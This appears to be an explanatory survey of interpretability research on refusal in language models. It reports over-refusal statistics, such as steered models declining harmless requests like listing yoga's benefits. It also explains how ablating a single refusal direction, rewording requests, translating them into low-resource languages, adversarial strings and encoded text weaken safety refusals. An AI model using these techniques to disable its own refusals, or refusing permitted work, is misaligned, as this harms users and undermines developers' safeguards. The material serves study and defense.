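# Why safety refusals in language models are fragile: refusal as a product of internal routes

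## What is a refusal, and how do researchers trace it inside a model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. Companies that release these models as chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, including requests for help with violence, fraud or other crimes. Declining a harmful request is called a refusal. Refusals are the safety measure users see most often, and they work inconsistently.

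A model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the same 572 harmful requests in fourteen languages. The model complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Refusal can also depend on the character a model is told to play. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that refusal rates differed significantly between characters in almost every model, although in some cases the model was refusing to play the character at all.

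If a request means the same thing each time but the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, something in its internal processing must differ. Interpretability researchers, who study what a trained network computes, look for that difference in the route, meaning the chain of internal components and signals that leads from an input to a refusal or to compliance.

### What counts, and where it comes from

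In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each reply by what it delivered, because a model sometimes announces a refusal and then answers anyway. Non-compliance can be explicit, with a phrase that negates the requested action, or implicit, so that the reader has to infer it. Across 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests, 17% complied fully and 4% partially. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request. Such a filter is a separate program around the model, so studying the model's own components can't explain these blocks. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) logged such blocks separately from refusals that the models wrote.

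Those written refusals come mostly from the later stages of training. Pretraining teaches the network to predict very large amounts of text, which yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations, some of which end in a refusal, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how the network computes) until it imitates them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Both procedures reward the model for the words it produces without specifying how it should arrive at a refusal, so it can learn any internal computation that produces those words on the training examples.

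### The parts of the network

Current chat models are nearly all transformers. For every token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the vector h, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer (Llama-3.1-8B has 32) reads it and adds to it twice:

h ← h + attention(h at this and all earlier positions)

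h ← h + MLP(h at this position)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each can pick up different information from the earlier text. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 1,152 heads in total. The MLP block, or feed-forward layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

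A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP block with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The set of weights the model uses therefore changes from token to token.

Every block adds its output to the same running vector, so a researcher can split the vector back into each block's contribution. A chat model also processes a few fixed formatting tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of its own reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the decision to refuse at one of these tokens, the last point before the model starts its reply, and many other studies measure it there or nearby.

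### A direction for refusal

If h has 4,096 entries, it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models, with a method that most later work has borrowed. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, 128 of each, recorded h at a fixed layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

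r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The dot product h·r̂ is the projection of h onto r̂, and it measures how far an input lies along the direction. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that changed refusal most reliably and disturbed other behaviour least.

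Two interventions then test what the direction does. Ablation removes it:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

After this step the projection onto r̂ is zero, whatever it was before. Steering adds the direction, with a number α to set the strength:

h′ = h + αr

If ablating a direction stops refusals, the model depended on that direction to refuse. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusals, which it is if adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Both results need a control, because any large enough disturbance may disrupt a model. For example, in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) repeated their removal experiment with a random direction instead.

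The formula for r compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, but a well-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. The average difference may therefore mix harm recognition (the internal representation that a request is harmful) with whatever produces the refusal. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted refused with answered requests instead, and Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse. Neither remedy fully separates the two as long as harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so the informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

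A toy model of such a case refuses whenever the projection onto r̂ exceeds 2. A harmful request in form A has a projection of 3, so the model refuses it. The same request in form B, perhaps another language, has a projection of 1, so the model answers. Harm has a separate direction, at right angles to r̂, along which both forms score 4. A third request, which is harmless but superficially resembles a harmful one, has a projection of 1 onto r̂ and scores 0 for harm. For simplicity, r has length 1, and steering uses α = 1.5.

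| Request | Harm score | Projection onto r̂ | After ablation | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, form A | 4 | 3, refused | 0, answered | 4.5, refused |
| Harmful, form B | 4 | 1, answered | 0, answered | 2.5, refused |
| Harmless lookalike | 0 | 1, answered | 0, answered | 2.5, refused |

Ablation sets every projection to 0 and leaves the harm scores unchanged, so the toy model still represents the harm in forms A and B but refuses neither. Steering makes it refuse form B, but also the harmless lookalike, which is over-refusal. No choice of α produces one refusal without the other, because form B and the lookalike have the same projection onto r̂. Only their harm scores differ, and the toy model's refusal rule doesn't use the harm score.

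### What each method can prove

The harm score in the toy example stands for the output of a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from internal activations. A probe usually computes σ(w·h + b), where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. High accuracy can be misleading. Frank (2026), who studied both harmful requests and politically censored topics in *How Alignment Routes*, notes that probes for political sensitivity can reach 100% accuracy even when trained on randomly shuffled labels. The difference appeared only when Frank tested the probes on a category of questions absent from their training, where those trained on real labels kept 91–100% accuracy and those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

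Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not whether later layers use it. Frank found that probes recognised politically sensitive questions with 93.8–99.0% accuracy in four models, yet the models' Chinese-language answers differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

Attribution measures a component's direct effect on the output by calculating how much the vector it adds to the residual stream, taken alone, raises the logits of typical refusal words over those of an ordinary answer. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement for whole blocks, comparing the support for refusal words in the residual stream just before and just after each attention or MLP update. These measurements show which components directly promote refusal, but they can miss a component that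 acts early and indirectly by activating others.

To catch those, researchers use activation interchange. They run the model on two matched prompts, one sensitive and one harmless, and replace a single component's activation in one run with its activation from the other. Suppose one attention head in the toy model adds 2 to the projection in form A and nothing in form B. Copying its activation from A into the run on B raises the projection from 1 to 3, and the model refuses. Copying it from B into the run on A lowers the projection from 3 to 1, and the model answers. Putting the harmless prompt's activation into the sensitive run tests whether the component is necessary for refusal, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient.

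Real effects are much smaller than that. Of the ten heads Frank tested by interchange in Qwen3-8B, the one with the strongest combined result ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by attribution. Swapping its activation closed 1.13% of the gap between matched prompts in the necessity test and 0.34% in the sufficiency test. None of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced a combined effect as large, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. But Frank tested only ten heads, and measured the likelihood of a particular continuation rather than whether the model refused.

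A head can have a causal effect on a number inside the model and still have little control over the reply. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, human raters still counted 32 refusals in 33 replies after Frank disabled the head identified by interchange, compared with 8 in 33 after an intervention on ten heads spread over several layers. Testing for control over the reply requires generating text and having someone read it.

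### How judges score compliance

Researchers usually use a program to judge whether a model has refused, because there are thousands of replies to read. The simplest programs search each reply for stock phrases of apology or refusal and count everything else as compliance. Arditi and colleagues used this method, but acknowledged that it doesn't measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, and added a second score from a classifier trained to detect harmful content.

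StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has a language model grade each reply by a written rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. A reply scores 0 if it is a refusal or contains nothing specific or convincing. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the harmful help in the replies by an average of 0.48, and the rubric overestimated it by an average of 0.01.

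The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how replies are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that phrase matching counted 96.0% of replies to requests in low-resource languages as successful jailbreaks, while a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 2.7% of the same replies. The gap arose partly because many replies only translated the request back. The 82.9% for Yoruba calls for some of the same caution. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and had a classifier label each one as refusal or compliance, so a muddled reply could count as compliance. Their figure is good evidence that the model often fails to refuse in Yoruba, but weaker evidence of how much usable harmful help it gives.

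Incoherent replies are a particular problem in interpretability work because an intervention may damage a model's language along with its refusals. Zhong and Li therefore used three labels: refusal, harmful answer, and degenerate, meaning neither refused nor harmful and typically incoherent or off-topic. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, 1.6% of replies were refusals, 42.2% were harmful answers and 56.2% were degenerate. The compliance rate for these replies is 98.4% if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, but 42.2% if only harmful answers count. Their average StrongREJECT score was 0.07, which looks almost safe. Published studies differ in which convention they follow; the judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe.

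Researchers disagree about how far to trust automatic judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance on the distorted text that attacks tend to produce. The sample included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so accuracy on ordinary replies is presumably higher. Some studies are designed to guard against judging errors. Jordan, for example, counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models, both from companies other than the tested model's, agreed that it was.

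### Two hypotheses

The global hypothesis holds that refusal follows from the meaning of the request. On this view, the model works out what the user wants, recognises the harm and declines, regardless of language, wording or role, as long as the meaning is clear. The route hypothesis holds that refusal depends on which components the input engages, so the model can refuse one request and comply with another that has the same meaning, even though it recognises the harm in both.

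Inconsistent behaviour alone does not show how a model produces a refusal. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms each and sent them to five widely used models. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests received a safe reply in the standard form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because repeating the standard form five times produced no new unsafe replies in the two models where they tried it. No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Harmless requests were also affected, with 6–18% newly refused in at least one form.

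The global hypothesis could still hold if the model understood some forms of the request less well, because the failure would then lie in comprehension rather than refusal. This is plausible for a language the model has barely seen, but much less so for an English paraphrase. If this explanation is right, a probe should find the harm signal weak or missing where refusal fails. The route hypothesis predicts the pattern seen in the toy model: the harm signal is still readable, the projection onto the refusal direction is lower, and copying some component's activation from the refused form restores the refusal.

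Reblitz-Richardson tested a stronger version of the global idea, on which refusal draws on everything that lets a model judge right and wrong, by swapping larger and larger portions of a model's moral representations between matched requests. In OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the effect on moral judgement grew with the size of the swap, while the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap covered a single direction for harm. A refusal that depends on one signal is more likely to fail when an unusual input weakens that signal. However, this result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that refusal there draws on broad moral content. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats internal accounts of safety training as hypotheses specific to a model and an intervention, and the difference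 between the OLMo-3 and Llama results supports this view for accounts of what refusal draws on.

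## Is refusal controlled by one direction or by many?

There is strong evidence that changing one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses. People often summarize this result, from Arditi and colleagues, as "refusal is a single direction", which also implies that no other direction would have the same effect and that refusal is stored in one place, so that finding the direction means finding the mechanism. Later work contradicts the idea that there is only one such direction, and experiments that change a direction can't show where in the network the model computes a refusal.

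### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. To find out whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they ablated it at every layer and token position while each model replied to 100 harmful requests. The models refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. To find out whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at only one layer while each model replied to 100 harmless requests. This made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

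They also measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing before it had written anything. Each model family tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, so the total probability P of those tokens gives a quick estimate:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means even odds of refusal. Ablating the direction lowered the average on harmful requests to between −4.2 and −14.4, depending on the model, and −4.2 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.5%. Adding the direction brought the average on harmless requests to between 0.1 and 7.7, or from roughly even odds to near certainty. The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal was weakest for Llama-3 70B. These averages slightly overstate the effects because they come from the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to choose the directions. The two tests on 100 requests used separate prompts.

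Ablation barely changed the models' other abilities, so general damage is unlikely to explain why they stopped refusing. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Every model's score on it fell, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

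Written instructions could still prevent most harmful answers from Llama-2 7B after the direction was removed. After ablation, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer that asks for safe answers. Two Qwen models that received the same instruction after ablation still answered more than three-quarters of the requests.

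The basic effect has held up in later work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while the model still answered all the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that the direction also carries over between languages. Its effects are weaker in models that reason before they answer.

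These results are compatible with more than one direction controlling refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction they found might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from average activations. They started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without otherwise changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The directions they found had smaller side effects than the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating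 the new direction lowered it to 56.7. Some of what the difference in means captures is apparently not needed for refusal.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction would work. Such a region is a cone, the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone contains every direction between b₁ and b₂. Negative multipliers are excluded because they could work against refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones were less reliable, however. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially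 in the smaller models.

So the original direction is not the only one that changes refusal. It's less clear that different directions correspond to different mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles, then ablating v leaves the projection onto r unchanged at that point in the network:

r·(h − (h·v̂)v̂) = r·h

But the later layers now work from an altered h, so they may add less along r than they otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction made the activations in later layers align less with the difference-in-means direction, and vice versa. Two such directions could be different points at which to interrupt the same process.

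Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one does not change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, although each additional one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together removed more refusals than ablating one, while combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not help. They also showed that a prompt alone can suppress one of the independent directions, so these directions are not merely artefacts of editing the model's activations.

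The results from Wollschläger and colleagues are the best evidence that refusal depends on more than one internal signal, but their search favored directions that reproduced the effects of the difference-in-means direction. This is because the target replies came from models in which that direction had been ablated or added. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their training procedure also enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, so two directions could still interact elsewhere.

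### Different reasons for declining

A model may decline a request for reasons other than harm, such as lacking an ability like drawing or the information it would need to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of declining in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

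In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the refusal directions for different categories varied widely. The directions for hate speech and for help with crime were nearly parallel (0.92), whereas those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average cosine of 0.96 or more. Some divergence is to be expected, though, because subtracting averages captures a category's topic along with the refusal.

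The table gives results for five of the directions in Gemma-2-9B. The steering figures are for an intermediate strength, and the last column shows the share of the model's usual refusals that disappeared when Joad and colleagues ablated each direction.

| Direction for | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmful requests refused under steering | Harmless requests refused under steering | Refusals removed by ablation |
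|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97% | 59% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 98% | 66% | 14.1% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 98% | 82% | 0.0% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 91% | 38% | 3.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92% | 38% | 0.0% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob, because steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. The range of over-refusal in the table, from 38% to 82%, does not necessarily contradict this, because the same amount of steering has a stronger effect along some directions than others. For six of the 11 directions, they tested a strength at which Gemma refused 65–71% of harmless requests, and at those strengths it refused 95–100% of harmful ones. The trade-off therefore looks similar, although Gemma already refused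 most harmful requests under weak steering, which left little room for the directions to differ. At the highest strength, the model refused nearly everything whichever direction they used, so the close agreement there is uninformative.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests, it cited its limits as an AI in every refusal, and when they used the general safety direction, it always cited safety or ethics. Each result comes from only 25 prompts, and the pattern was less clear in Llama-3-8B.

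Steering and ablation results need separate interpretations because every direction in the table can produce refusals, yet ablating any one of them leaves most of Gemma's refusals in place. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of categories eliminated 81.1% of refusals, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared component that the separate directions miss. The choice of prompts may matter as much as the mixture, since ablating another direction, built from the same safety dataset as the one in the table's first row but from a different selection of prompts, eliminated 75.8%.

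They looked for the shared component with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind of declining, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. All 11 lists shared between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer. This is a generous measure of overlap, because each list is a hundred times as long as the ten-feature sets they used for steering, and the lower entries may hardly distinguish refusals from answers.

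Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more tightly for topic by writing 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in each set asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private details. The other two are close rewordings of these that the model should answer. They subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for the prompt it rewords, which gave one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal.

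At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92–0.95 of each direction, scaled to length 1, lies along the line midway between them. This sounds like further evidence for a shared component, but it follows from the cosine c by arithmetic:

projection onto the midline = √((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.75, the projection is 0.94. Son and colleagues' probe results are more informative. A probe trained on safety-based refusals was also 80–86% accurate on knowledge-based ones, but a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety-based ones, where guessing would give 50%. The component specific to knowledge-based refusal separated the two types sharply only in the final layers. They therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

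The order in that account is less certain than the overlap. The gap between the two probes was already present in early layers, so the model represents some difference between the two types long before it generates a reason. Son and colleagues also kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the prompts were unusually clear cases.

### Over-refusal has its own geometry

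If a single direction controlled all refusals, weakening it should also correct the mistaken ones. Maskey and colleagues tested this by asking models to do harmless tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, on sensitive text. They counted any refusal as over-refusal, even if the text itself was harmful. Some developers would consider this definition too broad.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for refusing harmful requests was similar from task to task, and one direction captured 79.7% of the variation. For over-refusal, the best single direction captured only 46.9%. The activations for mistakenly refused prompts were close to those for answered prompts of the same task, so the activations for a mistakenly refused translation request were much closer to those for other translation requests than to those for a refused harmful request.

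Ablating the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Adjusting activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30%. This is a better tradeoff, although the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. The case for task-specific directions is also weaker outside Llama. One direction captured 74.6% of the over-refusal set in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B, only 4 to 6 points less than for harmful requests.

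### Why several directions need not make refusal robust

Whether several refusal directions act as separate safeguards depends on how later layers combine them. Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 2 onto each of two directions. If the model refuses when the sum of the projections exceeds 3, it refuses this request, because the sum is 4. Removing either direction lowers the sum to 2, and the model answers, so the second direction adds a point of failure rather than a backup. If the model instead refuses when either projection exceeds 1.5, it can lose one direction and still refuse.

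The cones are evidence of the fragile arrangement. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for single directions whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. This search would tend to miss a direction with a working backup, because the model would still refuse after that direction was removed. They also found that each additional ablation removed more refusals, which fits a model that adds several contributions together, none of which is enough alone to cause refusal.

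Even true backups help only if they fail independently. If several directions depend on the same earlier signal, unusual wording that weakens that signal weakens them all. In existing models, suppressing a single direction tends to disable refusal despite the redundancy. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better test is whether the model still refuses after losing one.

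### Why a direction is not a circuit

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that computes a behaviour. A refusal direction is a pattern in the residual stream, which every component can read from and add to. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, which blocks the signal regardless of which components produce or use it. A harmful request might have a projection of 3 onto the direction because one attention head added 3, or because thirty components added 0.1 each. Ablation sets the projection to 0 in both cases, and the model stops refusing.

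Steering has the same limitation. Adding the direction at one layer shows that later layers respond to it, but not which components normally produce it.

Locating the computation behind refusal requires experiments on individual components. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. They found that one adversarial string suppressed refusal by drawing these heads' attention away from the request. This work covers only some of the components involved in one small model, and it does not show how the heads detect a harmful request or how later layers use their output.

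Maskey and colleagues used activation interchange in Llama-3.1-8B, copying the output of single heads from answered prompts into refused ones. The most effective heads each reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. On harmful requests, they tested 15 heads, and no swap reversed any of the ten refusals. These results are evidence against a single head controlling the decision, but swapping one head at a time would give the same results if a small group of heads controlled it and could compensate for one another. In Frank's experiment on Phi-4-mini, for example, refusals became much rarer only when the intervention covered several heads.

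## How does recognising harm turn into refusing?

To refuse harmful requests reliably, a model needs an internal signal that a request is harmful and components that turn this signal into a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the harm signal from the refusal signal by studying the mistakes of chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They found that the two signals are clearest at different tokens.

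### Two positions and two directions

Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. The formatting tokens add no information about the request, because the model has processed all of it by the end of the instruction. But they do affect refusal, so the researchers compared the activations before and after them.

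Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations on requests it handled wrongly with its activations on two reference groups, harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered resembled the harmful reference group, and harmless requests that it refused resembled the harmless one. At the end of the prompt the pattern reversed, and requests were grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

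Another possible explanation for this pattern is that the activations at the end of the prompt also represent harm, but wrongly, so the model answers harmful requests because it misjudges them. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, each as a difference in means. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

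They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Refusals often open with words like "No", but here "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. The table shows the typical answers.

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
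|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction produces "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word, so this direction must do more than promote refusal. Adding the refusal direction produces "No" even when the request is harmful and "No" is the wrong answer, which suggests that it promotes refusal words regardless of the question. The test is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a large push towards "No" could hide a smaller push towards "Certainly".

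Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same strength. Measuring harm at the last token of the instruction can also mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the projection onto the harm direction depended largely on which token the instruction ended with. If harmful and harmless prompts in a dataset tend to end differently, a supposed harm direction may partly reflect differences in punctuation.

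*HARC* (2026) supports the broader separation, as it also reports separable directions for harm and refusal in safety-trained models. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. The route hypothesis predicts these results. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harm directions also varied more across categories of harm than the refusal directions, which suggests that several kinds of harm recognition feed into a more uniform process that produces the refusal signal.

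### A gate and its amplifiers

If harm recognition and refusal writing are separate, some components must connect them. Frank traced a circuit of this kind in Qwen3-8B, but for political censorship rather than harmful requests. The prompts were 120 questions on 15 topics that are politically sensitive in China, each paired with a similar question about another country. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 was paired with one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. The model refused only nine of the 120 questions, eight of them about Tiananmen Square, and gave factual, slanted or evasive answers to most of the rest. The circuit therefore concerns how the model handles sensitive topics in general, with refusal as only one outcome.

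The process has four steps in the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0:

1. In layers 15 and 16, the residual stream comes to distinguish sensitive questions from their counterparts. The signal depends on context, since the same word produces different probe scores in different framings.
2. A single attention head in layer 17 responds to this signal. It attends mostly to the sensitive words when there are any, and otherwise to punctuation. Frank calls it the gate.
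3. Several heads in layers 22 and 23 amplify the signal. They attend to formatting tokens rather than to the topic. Copying their activations into the run on a harmless question has little effect, which suggests that they strengthen a signal from elsewhere rather than start one.
4. Components in the last layers add most of the direct support for refusal words.

The gate is the head whose activation, when swapped, closed 1.13% of the gap between matched prompts. To test whether later heads depend on it, Frank silenced it and measured their contributions again. Five of the six amplifiers weakened by 5–26%, while the sixth strengthened by about 10%. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, silencing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. Even the most affected amplifier kept about three-quarters of its contribution, so the gate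 can't be the only source of the signal.

Frank repeated the analysis with harmful requests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Both had an early head that later heads partly depended on, although the heads were in different places in the two models. Earlier versions of the paper described this pattern in twelve models. The October 2026 version limits the full account to these three and treats the tests of the other nine as preliminary screens. Those screens don't show that the heads found in different models correspond to one another.

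The effects on replies varied by intervention and model. In Phi-4-mini, the intervention on ten heads across several layers removed most refusals, but interventions on five heads in the gate's layer and on seven heads in a later layer each left 30 of 33 in place. In Gemma-2-2B, 29 of 30 refusals remained even after an intervention on all the groups of heads that Frank had identified. The size of the change in the residual stream was also a poor guide to individual replies in Phi-4-mini. Among replies produced under the same intervention, it was almost uncorrelated with whether the model still refused (r = −0.09).

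So the gate is better understood as one early trigger among several than as a switch for refusal. Its position may still help explain why refusals are fragile. When Frank gave the models encoded requests, the signal was weak at the gate's layer and rose only in later layers, and the models mostly tried to decode the text instead of refusing. It is unclear whether the later rise means that the models had understood the requests.

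### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a similar sequence for harmful requests in six models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. They then scored every attention head by how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to that word:

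detection score = average(attention to the word in the harmful prompt − attention to its replacement in the harmless prompt)

The heads with the highest scores are the detection heads. To find components that act later, Chu and colleagues compared the residual stream during a refusal with that during a helpful reply, which gives a refusal direction for each layer. Refusal heads are the attention heads that add most to this direction, and safety neurons are the individual MLP units that do the same. Safety neurons receive input only from their own position, so they can respond to a harmful word elsewhere in the prompt only after attention has brought that information to them.

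Chu and colleagues used an interchange experiment to test whether the refusal heads depend on the detection heads. They swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In five of the six models, putting the harmless output into the harmful run closed 19.5–34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the opposite swap closed 39.4–70.6%. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%.

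These effects aren't comparable with Frank's much smaller 1%, because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole set of heads at once and measured the effect on other heads inside the model, whereas Frank swapped one head and measured the likelihood of a continuation. The way the detection heads were selected also leaves some doubt about what they do. Each pair differs in only one word, so the score can't distinguish a head that responds to harmful intent from one that responds to alarming words. A head that responds to alarming words would miss harmful requests in unusual wording and contribute to over-refusal.

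Chu and colleagues then used the circuit to strengthen refusal. They doubled the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. These edits permanently change the weights and need no further training. They then attacked each edited model with an automated search for adversarial text. On average, about 70% of replies were safe, up from 43% in the original models. The share rose from 10% to 18% in Guanaco and from 30% to 70% in Qwen2.5.

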